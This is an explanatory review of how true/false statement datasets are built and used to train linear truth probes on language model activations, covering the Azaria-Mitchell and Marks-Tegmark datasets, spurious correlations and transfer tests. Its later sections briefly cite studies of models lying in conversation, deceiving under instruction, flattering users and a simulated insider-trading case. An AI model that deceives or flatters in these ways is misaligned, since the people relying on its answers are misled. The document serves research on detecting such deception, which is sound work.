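# Curated true/false statement datasets for training language model truth probes

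## How a truth probe learns from labelled statements

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts whether the statement the model has just processed is true. Researchers train it on statements they already know to be true or false, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false), and then apply it to new ones. They are interested in probes because language models produce falsehoods, and asking a model what it believes only yields more text that is equally doubtful, as Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. A probe might avoid this problem because it uses the model's activations instead of its answers.

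The method predates its use on truth. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached simple classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks to measure how well each layer separated the image categories. They compared these probes to thermometers because many can be placed inside a network without altering what they measure. Truth probes likewise leave the language model fixed while the classifier learns. Because the classifier learns only from activations and labels, it can use any property that separates the true statements from the false ones in the dataset, including properties unrelated to truth.

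### From a sentence to an activation

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector using information from that token and the ones before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) centres its experiments on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

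The model computes an activation for every token at every layer, and the researcher usually keeps just one. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so in the statement about Baghdad, the activation over "The" cannot depend on "Baghdad" or "China". Most researchers therefore use the activation over the last word or the full stop, which can depend on the whole statement.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested whether the end of the sentence matters. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending in the claim that Chicago is in Canada, which the model was to mark TRUE or FALSE. Then they replaced single activations with those from an otherwise identical prompt about Toronto and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE. Replacing activations over the city's name and at the very end of the prompt moved the answer, as expected. So did replacing those over the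 statement's last word and full stop, which suggests that the model gathers information about the whole claim there. Marks and Tegmark chose the full stop because activations over the last word sometimes grouped by that word, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or not. Levinstein and Herrmann, using other statements and a larger LLaMA model, found that the choice between the two positions made little difference.

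The choice of layer matters more. Marks and Tegmark used layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B for much of their analysis, and Poulis and colleagues fitted a separate probe at every layer. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), probe accuracy peaks in the middle layers for every model and dataset tested.

The researcher attaches the label, 0 for false, to the Baghdad activation and repeats the procedure for the rest of the dataset. Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 of their 1,594 statements about cities. Their classifier received a table with 1,116 rows, each made up of 4,096 numbers and a label, but not the sentences themselves.

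### Fitting the classifier

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p(true) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The list of weights w is the truth direction. The probe gives a value near 1 to activations far along this direction and a value near 0 to those far the opposite way. Many researchers subtract the average activation from every row and leave out b, so the probe learns only the direction.

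Logistic regression, the most common way to find w, starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio note, so there are no false bottoms in which the search can get stuck. A simpler alternative needs no search at all. One averages the activations of the true statements (μ⁺) and those of the false statements (μ⁻) and takes the difference of means as the direction:

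θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

Marks and Tegmark favor the difference of means, arguing that logistic regression can tilt away from the direction that encodes truth to avoid interference from another feature. They tested this by adding each method's direction to the activations of false statements and checking whether the model then labelled them as true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements just like true ones, a difference-of-means direction from city statements scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B, while a logistic-regression direction scored 0.13. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. The two methods classified statements about equally well in the larger models. Marks and Tegmark also prove that if both classes follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, correcting the difference of means for that spread gives the logistic-regression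 direction.

More elaborate classifiers have not shown a clear advantage. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, two linear methods, logistic regression and the support vector machine, beat a small neural network. The difference of means also reached reasonable accuracy.

A probe with 4,096 weights and 1,116 training statements can usually fit every label, even if the labels are random. Many different directions perfectly separate the true training statements from the false ones, and the choice of method cannot fix this shortage of constraints. Which of these directions generalise to other statements depends heavily on what else varied along with truth in the dataset.

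### Two properties that coincide

A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose an activation had only two coordinates. One is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The other is +1 if the sentence has the style of an encyclopaedia and −1 if it does not. A careless builder copies the true statements from an encyclopaedia and makes up the false ones in casual language. Every true statement then sits at (1, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1), and the difference of means is

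(1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2).

The probe gives equal weight to style and truth. It makes no errors on new statements from the same source, where each true statement scores 4 and each false one scores −4. But a true statement in casual language, at (1, −1), scores 2 − 2 = 0, which σ turns into a probability of one half. If style varies more than truth, the probe can misclassify a casual true statement. For example, with true statements at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2), the direction becomes (2, 4). A casual true statement at (1, −2) then scores 2 − 8 = −6, and the probe classifies it as false with near certainty.

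More data from the same source would not help, because the direction (2, 0), which follows truth alone, and the direction (0, 2), which follows style alone, both separate the original points without error. It would help to add equally many true statements in casual language, at (1, −1), and false ones in encyclopaedic style, at (−1, 1). The mean of the true statements is then (1, 0) and the mean of the false ones is (−1, 0), so their difference is (2, 0), which no longer includes style.

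The proportions matter for this method. If nine statements in ten keep the old pairing, the direction is (2, 1.6), and a true statement scores 3.6 in encyclopaedic style but only 0.4 in casual language. Logistic regression is less sensitive to the proportions. When a straight line can separate the data, it moves towards the line with the widest margin, which in this example ignores style if there are any exceptions to the pairing. But it approaches that line slowly, and researchers tend to stop early or penalise large weights, so rare exceptions have less effect in practice than in theory.

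Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a probe for the property "true and expressed in the style of Wikipedia" would have done very well on the topic-by-topic collection of facts that Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023. They compare this to an image classifier trained only on cows on grass and camels on sand, which then labels a cow on a beach as a camel. Such coincidences are easy to find in real data. Across Marks and Tegmark's city statements, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the sentence, so a probe that detected likely text would look like a fairly good truth probe on those statements.

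### Accuracy, AUROC and the transfer test

Accuracy is the share of statements that the probe classifies correctly, normally with 0.5 as the cut-off. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not use a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1. Accuracy is three out of five, because the probe misclassifies the statements at 0.4 and 0.6. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a true and a false statement, so AUROC is about 0.83.

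Accuracy and AUROC can diverge when a probe is tested on a new kind of sentence. If all the scores shift upwards, every statement may score above 0.5 and accuracy drops to the share of true statements, while AUROC stays the same as long as the order of the scores does. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUROC of 0 means that every false statement scores above every true one, so the probe has found something that tracks truth closely but with the wrong sign. Neither measure has a fixed meaning on its own, a point *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) makes about probes in general. A score of 0.9 is unimpressive if a classifier that sees only the words of the statements also reaches 0.9.

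Researchers hold back some statements for testing. Marks and Tegmark set aside 20 per cent, and Poulis and colleagues 30 per cent. Testing on these statements can show that a probe has merely memorised its training rows, but not that it has learned a coincidence, because the held-back statements contain the same coincidences. In the two-dimensional example, they would also sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). To check for this, researchers use a transfer test, in which they train a probe on one dataset and test it, unchanged, on another where the coincidence is absent or reversed.

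Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes had an almost perfect AUROC on held-out affirmative statements. On negated versions of the same sentences ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. Someone who chose a layer by its score on held-out affirmative statements could easily have picked a probe that was inverted on negated ones.

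von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, come close to reproducing the two-dimensional example in a real model, Llama 3.3 70B. They compared eight existing linear probes that differ mainly in their training data. One of their tests sets truth against obedience to instructions: the model must put its answer in square brackets, and the correct sum appears in round brackets while a wrong sum appears in square ones. A probe trained on city locations and Spanish vocabulary, in affirmative and negated form, scored an AUROC of 0.070. A version of it adapted to chat format scored 0.105. The researchers then added questions about chemical symbols in which the instructions demand the wrong answer, so that the true reply is the disobedient one. These play the part of the points at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and with them the score rose to 1.000.

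That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because von Klinski and colleagues built the added questions to break exactly this link, as they acknowledge. Better evidence comes from a separate set of answers, where the model was told to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. With true and false answers placed under the same role-play instruction, the new probe reached an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.885 for the chat-format probe.

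A model can have a general representation of truth even if a probe trained on one dataset fails to transfer to another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including empirical facts, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four. AUROC fell to about 0.55 on answers in which the model had abandoned its original view to agree with the user. It was equally low on statements the model made after being asked to pretend to be dishonest. In that dataset, however, the researchers count true statements as the lies, so part of the failure comes from a change in what the label means. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so the activations did contain a direction that works across the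 datasets, but the narrower datasets were not enough to identify it.

### What the builder of a dataset decides

Several of the dataset builder's choices affect which properties coincide with the label. The facts may come from a table of cities, an encyclopaedia, an existing benchmark or another language model, and these sources differ in subject and style. A clumsy method of producing false statements leaves clues. If no true statement ends in "Vietnam", for example, that word alone marks a statement as false. The share of true statements affects the probe's cut-off and how to interpret a given accuracy. A set with only affirmative statements cannot distinguish truth from a close association between two names. A single fixed template keeps style constant but doesn't show how the probe will behave on other phrasings. The probe learns only to predict the labels, so if the labels repeat textbook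 errors, it may score best by tracking what the textbooks say, as Levinstein and Herrmann observe.

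## The first topic-by-topic collection of true and false facts

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, had few earlier examples to guide these choices. They suspected that a language model must represent whether a sentence is true, because this helps it predict what comes next. For example, a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to add that this is a misconception from the past, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to the other planets. If so, a probe should be able to find this representation of truth in the model's activations.

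To test this, Azaria and Mitchell needed clearly labeled statements about facts likely to be in the model's training data. The statements also had to cover several disjoint topics, so that they could train a probe on some topics and test it on another. They found no existing dataset that met these conditions. They describe FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, as highly relevant. It pairs each claim with a passage, and the task is to decide whether the passage supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. But FEVER lacks simple sentences that are clearly true or false without the passage, and it isn't divided into topics.

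### Six topics and their sources

Azaria and Mitchell therefore built their own collection of 6,084 sentences, the true-false dataset.

| Topic | Sentences | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | SimpleMaps, a database of cities |
| Inventions | 876 | Wikipedia's list of inventors |
| Chemical elements | 930 | PubChem's periodic table |
| Animals | 1,008 | National Geographic Kids |
| Companies | 1,200 | Top 200 of the Forbes Global 2000 list for 2022 |
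| Scientific facts | 612 | ChatGPT, with two human checkers |

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment and reported that half of the sentences in each topic are true, except in Inventions, where the share is 53 per cent. They also object that the collection ignores what a particular model knows. A periodic table is a reliable source for labels, but a small model may never have learned some of the facts in it. If a probe fails on such a fact, the failure is weak evidence of how the model represents truth.

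### Making false statements by swapping rows

The statements for every topic except Scientific Facts come from tables, with one row for each city, inventor, element, animal or company and one column for each property. The row for hydrogen, for example, contains the atomic number 1, the symbol H, the standard state "gas", the group "nonmetal" and the distinguishing fact that hydrogen is the most abundant element in the universe.

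To make a true statement, the program puts the name and one property into a template, producing "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1." To make a false one, it copies the value from the same column of another row chosen at random. If that row is selenium's, the result is "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34."

Atomic numbers are unique, so taking the value from any other row produces a false statement. Other columns contain repeated values. If the original element is a gas and the program takes the standard state from helium's row, the statement would be true but labeled "false". The program therefore compares the two values and, if they match, draws new rows until it finds a different value. This check only catches identical entries, so it misses a different value that is also correct.

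The row swap takes less work than writing falsehoods by hand, and it works on any table with a few columns. The true and false versions of a statement also share a subject and a template, so within these topics they cannot differ in style the way encyclopaedic truths and casual falsehoods do. The swap can still leave subtler statistical clues in the choice of values.

The dataset is also hard to regenerate. Servedio and colleagues obtained the original code and found that it does not fix the random seed, the number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Each run therefore produces different false statements, so reproducing the published results requires the released file.

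### Training on five topics and testing on the sixth

Azaria and Mitchell trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. To test on elements, for instance, they trained on the 5,154 sentences about the other topics. Learning which cities go with which countries would not help a probe classify sentences about elements. They wanted the probe to detect what the model "believes", in their word, rather than learn how the facts within one topic are related.

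Testing a probe on a held-out topic is a fairly mild test of transfer. In all six topics, most sentences are short and affirmative, and five topics use the same method to make false statements. If some other feature happens to correlate with truth throughout the collection, it will therefore also do so in the held-out topic, and a probe that relies on it can still score well. Levinstein and Herrmann exposed one such weakness when they added negations to two of the topics and most of their probes scored below chance.

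The probe was a small neural network instead of a linear classifier, with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Its input was the activation at the last token, which Servedio and colleagues learned from the code. Azaria and Mitchell tried five layers in each of two Meta models, OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-2-7B. They trained every probe three times from different random starting weights and averaged the accuracies. The results at the best layer of each model were as follows.

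| Held-out topic | OPT-6.7B, layer 20 | LLaMA-2-7B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81% | 92% |
| Inventions | 73% | 89% |
| Chemical elements | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | 61% | 78% |
| Companies | 81% | 87% |
| Scientific facts | 68% | 83% |
| Average | 71% | 83% |

By comparison, the same kind of classifier averaged 54 per cent on sentence representations from BERT, an older language model. Asking OPT-6.7B directly, with three or five labelled examples in the prompt, also gave 54 per cent.

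These figures depend a good deal on the choice of layer. At the last layer, the averages were 64 per cent for OPT-6.7B and 71 per cent for LLaMA-2-7B. Azaria and Mitchell compared layers on the same topics they used for testing, which makes the best layer look slightly better than it would on fresh data. The figures are stable, though. Servedio and colleagues trained 20 probes per layer and got averages of 71 and 83 per cent at the two models' best layers, and no single topic moved by more than 1.5 percentage points.

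Azaria and Mitchell also tested how much the network could memorise. With layer 20 of OPT-6.7B, it reached 86.4 per cent accuracy on its own training data, but only 62.5 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random. They conclude that the network cannot fully memorise the data and must be using some structure in it. However, the network's first layer alone has more than a million weights, so it could probably have memorised more if it had been trained for longer than five passes through the data. The test also cannot show that the structure is truth, because shuffling the labels would break their link to any other feature that happened to correlate with truth.

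### Why some topics were harder

Azaria and Mitchell conjecture, but did not test, that the topics differ because the models' training data contain a lot of text about cities and companies, but less about chemical elements and less common animals.

Some later figures fit the idea. For a new version of the dataset, Servedio and colleagues kept a fact only if the model ranked the true sentence in the most probable tenth of all the sentences they could make by changing the value, and if there was a plausible false sentence to pair with it. With LLaMA-2-7B, this left 674 sentences about cities and 326 about companies, but only 118 about elements and 116 about animals. The original topics are all of broadly similar size, so elements and animals lost far more than the others. But the filter is also hard to pass when a property has few possible values. An element's standard state has only three,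 so a top-tenth cutoff makes little sense for it. The low counts may therefore partly reflect which properties the tables include.

The filtering also did not make the element sentences easier to classify. Probes on layer 16 of LLaMA-2-7B classified 66 to 68 per cent of the remaining ones correctly, about the same as before. If accuracy had been low only because the model didn't know the facts, it should have risen. But the new false statements were more plausible than the old ones, which may have cancelled out a gain.

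Another possibility is that the model represents truth differently for chemistry than for geography. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (2024) provides some evidence against this. It compares the truth directions of the six topics after adding a prompt to the statements. The direction for elements had a cosine similarity of 0.78 to 0.83 with those for the other topics (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). That is high for vectors with thousands of coordinates, though the added prompt may have contributed.

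### Awkward sentences

Table entries do not always fit the sentence templates. National Geographic Kids classes the llama as a herbivore, and the template for diets turns this into "The llama has a diet of herbivore." Other true sentences are grammatical but odd, such as "The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion." The false statement "The crocodile has a habitat of various" is barely meaningful enough to be true or false. The statements about inventions include "Narinder Singh Kapany invented the programming language (theoretical)."

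True and false sentences share the same templates, so clumsy grammar alone does not reveal the label, but it does make a probe's errors hard to interpret. If a probe misclassifies the crocodile sentence, the probe may have failed to find the model's representation of truth, or the sentence may have had no clear meaning for the model to represent.

Many of the false statements, by contrast, are too easy. Servedio and colleagues cite "The zebra uses flying for locomotion" as trivially wrong, and argue that success on such sentences may not carry over to subtle errors. Swapping the longer descriptions produces even stranger sentences, including one that describes a whale with a long, tubular snout that digs up termites. A probe can reject that sentence just by detecting that whales and termites seldom appear together. The Cities topic also contains sentences such as "Rome is the name of a country",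 where the only alternative to "country" is "city".

Marks and Tegmark called the statements "confusing" and built simpler ones for their own experiments. They kept the 1,200 sentences about companies for testing, as part of what they call uncurated data, which is sometimes ambiguous or malformed. An example from the company set is the false claim that Exxon Mobil provides banking and financial services. Testing on these sentences seems sensible because a probe trained on clean statements should also work on clumsy ones, whereas training on clumsy statements makes it harder to know what the probe has learned.

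### Later versions and reuse

The collection spread quickly, and in more than one version. Azaria and Mitchell gave Levinstein and Herrmann an additional set called Capitals, with 10,000 examples, more than the six original topics combined. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023), which used the data before their public release, lists 7,573 sentences about cities after removing duplicates, compared with the published 1,458, while the other five topics match their published sizes. Results on "Cities" from different papers may therefore refer to quite different sets of sentences.

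Levinstein and Herrmann used the six topics and Capitals to rebuild the experiment on the 60-layer LLaMA-30B. They tested layers 52, 56 and 60 and reported the best of ten probes in each case, which is more generous than Azaria and Mitchell's average of three. At layer 56, accuracy was 97 per cent on Capitals, 88 on Cities, 83 on Inventions, 82 on Scientific Facts, 79 on elements, 77 on companies and 73 on animals. The Capitals score is less impressive than it looks because this supposedly new topic overlaps substantially with Cities, which was in the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that the overlap explains some of that accuracy.

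Without Capitals, the average at layer 56 is 80 per cent, slightly below the 83 per cent for the much smaller LLaMA-2-7B. All three layers are near the end of the network, where the probes on LLaMA-2-7B also did worse, so the lower average does not mean that the larger model represents truth less well. Accuracy was slightly higher for elements than for companies, whereas in OPT-6.7B it was almost 20 points lower. A topic's difficulty evidently depends on the model and the layer as well as on the sentences.

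Later researchers mostly used selected parts of the collection. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) uses subsets of four topics: element symbols, animal classes, the countries where inventors lived, and scientific facts. It combines these with Marks and Tegmark's sentences about cities and Spanish words and adds a negated version of every statement. Each subset except the scientific facts follows a single template, which removes most of the awkward sentences but also reduces variety, since a topic that once covered several properties now covers one.

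This selection became a standard dataset in 2025. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses it to study models instructed to deceive. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) applies it to models whose weights are stored at lower precision, and *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) to models with some of their weights removed. Some of the selected sentences were still ambiguous. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) adds "The inventor" before names such as Thomas Edison's because several people can share a name.

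*Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs* also uses the scientific facts, but to study how 15 models produce lies. The researchers first filtered the statements to make sure that the models could give the correct answers, a step that Azaria and Mitchell's procedure lacks. For cities, however, a cleaner alternative has partly replaced the original collection. Poulis and colleagues took their city statements from Marks and Tegmark, who filled a single template from a filtered list of large cities.

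## Filling sentence templates from tables of cities and words

Azaria and Mitchell took their tables more or less as they found them and had a program check each false value as it drew it. Marks and Tegmark did more of the work in advance. They wanted statements that were uncontroversial, unambiguous and simple enough for the models to understand, so they picked relations with one correct answer and deleted troublesome items before generating most of their sentences. The general procedure has five steps:

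1. Choose a table and a relation that gives each item exactly one correct value, such as the country a city is in.
2. Delete rows that could lead to a wrong label, or that state a fact the model is unlikely to know.
3. Put an item and its correct value into the template to make a true statement.
4. Put an item and a wrong value into the same template to make a false one.
5. Check the results and delete anything ambiguous.

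A few lines of code can fill the template, but choosing the relation and the filters takes more thought, because the program will apply a bad rule to every row without raising an error.

### The city statements

The cities come from GeoNames, a public database of place names, and the template is "The city of [city] is in [country]." Marks and Tegmark kept a city only if it had more than 500,000 inhabitants, shared its name with no other city on the list, was in a country on their list of widely recognised countries, and was not a city-state. They don't explain each filter, but it is fairly easy to see what could go wrong without them.

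The GeoNames list includes places with only about 1,000 inhabitants. A statement about such a place would have the right label, but if the name hardly appeared in a model's training data, the model could not represent whether the statement was true, and the probe would be trained on noise. But population is only a rough guide to which cities a model has learned about. The population filter keeps Bokaro in India, which appears in the statements that *Represented but misread* (2026) takes from this set, and removes Geneva and Florence, which are smaller but surely more common in English text.

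Shared city names cause wrong labels. India and Pakistan each have a Hyderabad with more than a million people. If a program took the Indian city and picked Pakistan as the wrong country, it would label "The city of Hyderabad is in Pakistan" false, though the sentence is true. Marks and Tegmark do not specify whether they compared names before or after removing the smaller cities. If they did it afterwards, Paris stays in the dataset even though Texas also has a Paris, and "The city of Paris is in the United States" counts as false. Few people would object to that label, but it is correct only if the reader is thinking of Paris, France.

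The list of recognised countries filters out cities like Hargeisa, the capital of Somaliland, which governs itself but which most governments regard as part of Somalia. Any label for Hargeisa would favour one side of the dispute. But the filter checks only the country in each row, so a disputed city can remain if that country is on the list. One of Marks and Tegmark's examples of a true statement puts Sevastopol in Ukraine. Most governments would agree, but Russia annexed the city in 2014 and governs it, and a model's training data contains many sentences that contradict the label if it includes Russian text.

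City-states produce sentences such as "The city of Singapore is in Singapore." The label is correct, but a model can predict it by matching two words, and a probe could learn to detect the repetition. The rule as described would not remove Mexico City or Kuwait City, whose names also contain the country's name.

Each remaining city yields one true and one false statement. The country in the false statement is sampled in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements. Marks and Tegmark list 1,496 statements, or 748 pairs, and *Represented but misread* also reports 748 pairs. Poulis and colleagues report 1,594 statements for what should be the same set, so either their copy differs from the original or one of the figures is wrong.

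Each city appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, so its name alone can't be used to predict the label. Garg measured how well the full wording predicts it, using classifiers that saw only the text and were tested on city–country pairs left out of training. On a scale where 0 means no better than knowing the base rate and 1 means perfect prediction, a linear classifier scored 0.001 and one made of small decision trees scored 0.035. Whatever a probe picks up from the activations is therefore not a simple regularity in the words.

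The pairs complicate the split into training and test data. If the true statement about Bokaro is in the training set and the false one is in the test set, a probe that has linked the name to the label "true" will misclassify the false statement, and its score will understate how well it does on new cities. *Represented but misread* avoids this by keeping both statements of a pair in the same set.

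### The Spanish words

For their second table, Marks and Tegmark used a list of common Spanish words with English translations and the template "The Spanish word '[Spanish word]' means '[English word]'." Half of the Spanish words kept their correct translation, as in "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'", and the other half received a random wrong one from the list. One false statement translates "silla", which means chair, as "neighbor". Each Spanish word appears in only one statement, unlike the cities.

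Marks, who speaks Spanish, then read the statements and deleted those whose Spanish word had several reasonable translations or was otherwise ambiguous, which left 354. A program could not easily have done this. "Banco", for example, can mean either "bank" or "bench". If the table gives only "bank" and the program draws "bench" from another row, it will label a correct translation false because the two English words differ.

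*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) faced the same problem with its lists of translations and antonyms, in which some words had more than one entry. The antonym list gave both "difficult" and "complex" as opposites of "simple". The researchers had GPT-4 choose one answer for each such word and checked its choices by hand. This is good enough for testing whether a model can produce an expected answer, but not for labelling statements as true or false, because "complex" is still an acceptable opposite of "simple" after it has been deleted from the table. Dropping the word altogether, as Marks did, is safer, but it tends to remove common words, which usually have the most meanings, and somebody has to read every row. *Function Vectors* has 5,200 English–Spanish pairs, about fifteen times as many as the truth dataset has statements.

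In the Spanish statements, truth is hard to separate from how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark report a correlation of 0.95 between a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it, compared with 0.85 for the cities statements. They also trained probes on text that makes no factual claims, labeled by whether the last token was a likely or an unlikely continuation. These probes classified the Spanish statements accurately, so a high score on this set is weak evidence that a probe detects truth and not just plausible text. The same probes did worse than chance on sets where true statements tend to be less likely than false ones, including some negated sets.

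The two sets are more useful together because they share so few words. In one of Marks and Tegmark's transfer tests, probes trained on affirmative and negated city statements classified negated statements about Spanish words with 96 per cent accuracy on LLaMA-2-13B and 99 per cent on LLaMA-2-70B. Garg's classifier, which used only the wording, scored 50 per cent on the same task, no better than guessing. The probes must therefore have carried over something from the city statements to the Spanish ones that is not in the wording alone.

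A finding from one table may not hold for the other. Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-2-70B gathers information about the whole statement at the full stop in the city statements, but not in the Spanish ones. This check is worth repeating for any new template.

### Six topics in one collection

With only two tables, there are not many ways to test a probe on an unfamiliar topic. Bürger and colleagues widened the choice by combining Marks and Tegmark's two tables with parts of Azaria and Mitchell's collection. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* gives the sizes of the six affirmative sets:

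| Set | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| animal_class | The giant anteater is a fish. (false) | 164 |
| cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. (false) | 1,496 |
| element_symb | Indium has the symbol As. (false) | 186 |
| facts | The Earth is the third planet from the sun. (true) | 561 |
| inventors | Galileo Galilei lived in Italy. (true) | 406 |
| sp_en_trans | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. (false) | 354 |

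The total is 3,167, which matches the count in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*.

The selection leaves out Azaria and Mitchell's sentences about companies and cities, as well as those about animals' diets and habitats and inventors' inventions. Of the 930 sentences about elements, which covered five properties, it keeps the 186 about symbols, a fifth of the total. It also keeps 561 of the 612 scientific facts. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* describes all the sets except the scientific facts as simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous.

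Statements about cities make up 47 per cent of the total, nine times as many as those about animal classes, so a researcher who pools the six sets without sampling them equally trains the probe largely on geography. Statements about cities and inventors both end in the name of a country, which makes a transfer test between these two topics easier than one between cities and chemical symbols.

Bürger and colleagues also used German versions of affirmative and negated statements when they examined how many directions the models need to represent truth. Translation is an attractive way to extend these datasets because the facts and labels stay the same while nearly all the words change. A probe that relied on particular English words should fail on the German sentences. The Spanish set is an exception, since its facts are about English words. "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'two'" needs a new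 value in German, "zwei", and an ambiguous German word could bring back the problem Marks had removed by hand.

Training on such simple sentences can produce a probe that works in more realistic settings, though how well is uncertain. Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier on affirmative and negated statements from these topics, learning separate directions for truth and polarity, then tested it on lies that a model told in conversation. Their conference abstract reports 82 per cent accuracy. Their online summary reports 95 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for logistic regression, on 52 scenarios with Llama 3 8B. Neither figure is strong evidence of the classifier's accuracy, because the scenarios are few and the two reports differ so much. The difference between the classifiers suggests that what a probe learns from these datasets also depends on the training method.

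### Relations with a single answer

The procedure works well for cities because each city is in one country, so a statement that pairs a city with a country is true if the country matches the one in the table and false otherwise. If the country column contains n different values, each row provides one true statement and n − 1 false ones, and the builder does not need to know anything else about the subject.

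The generated labels are correct only if each name refers to one item, each item has one value, and different values exclude each other. Hyderabad breaks the first condition because India and Pakistan each have a city with that name, and "banco" breaks the second because it can mean "bank" or "bench" in Spanish. A table of animals would break the third if it listed some as "mammal" and others as "vertebrate", since a program could then label "The dog is a vertebrate" as false.

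By this standard, the inventors are the weakest of the five sets with a template, because people move between countries. Nikola Tesla spent most of his career in the United States, but he also worked in Paris in the 1880s, so a program that drew "France" for him would produce a true statement and label it false. Adding "The inventor" before the name does not prevent this mistake. Drugs have the same problem, because many treat more than one disease. The medical statements in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) use the template "[drug] is indicated for the treatment of [disease/condition]", with shuffled pairs as the false ones. A builder needs the full list of each drug's approved uses to be sure that a shuffled pair is false.

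A program can build longer facts by linking tables. If one table gives the country of each city and another gives the currency of each country, it can write "The city of Osaka is in a country that uses the yen." The statement still has a single answer because each step has one. The check for false statements must compare currencies instead of countries, because swapping France for Germany would leave the sentence true, since both use the euro.

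Many ordinary facts do not fit this format. "Most birds can fly" is about a whole class and allows exceptions. "Salt lowers the freezing point of water" describes a cause, and there is no obvious column of alternative values to draw from. For more variety, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of probes for detecting deception, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 11 additional training sets, prompting it for 100 true and 100 false statements per category. The categories range from simple comparisons to chains of several inferences. These sets are more varied, but their labels are harder to verify because they do not come from a table.

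### Use in 2025 and 2026

The old sets are still used despite these limits. Convenience must be part of the reason, since Bürger and colleagues published all their datasets and code for extracting the activations, some of it adapted from Marks and Tegmark's. The 2025 studies of deceptive instructions, lower-precision weights and pruning all used the six topics. In 2026, Poulis and colleagues trained on the city statements, as did *Represented but misread*, which compares models before and after the additional training that turns them into assistants. It fits a probe at every layer of one version and tests it on the other to find out whether that training changed how the model represents truth or only how it answers.

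*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) uses the true/false sets only for testing. It trains probes on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish likely from unlikely text. Probes that use vectors derived from part of a layer transfer better to the true/false statements than probes that use the layer's activations. The paper takes this as evidence that these vectors capture how the model comes to output a truthful statement. High scores on the Spanish words would be weak evidence for that, because truth and likelihood coincide so closely in those statements.

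*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* draws its city set from the same table but changes the filters. It lowers the population limit to 30,000, which adds many cities, including more that a model may not know. It also excludes Antarctica, which has no effect because no settlement there meets the population limit. It drops "The city of" where the phrase is redundant, which improves on the original template's "the city of Al Ain City".

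Others have moved away from tables of cities and words. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) uses ten datasets but neither of Marks and Tegmark's two tables. Five are Ying and colleagues' sets for different kinds of truth, which total about 8,000 statements. The other five contain lies and deceptive behaviour, including answers that flatter the user and a simulated case of insider trading.

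## How the false statements are produced

A false statement about which country Baghdad is in can name any country except Iraq. How the dataset builder picks the wrong value matters because each method gives the false statements something in common besides being false.

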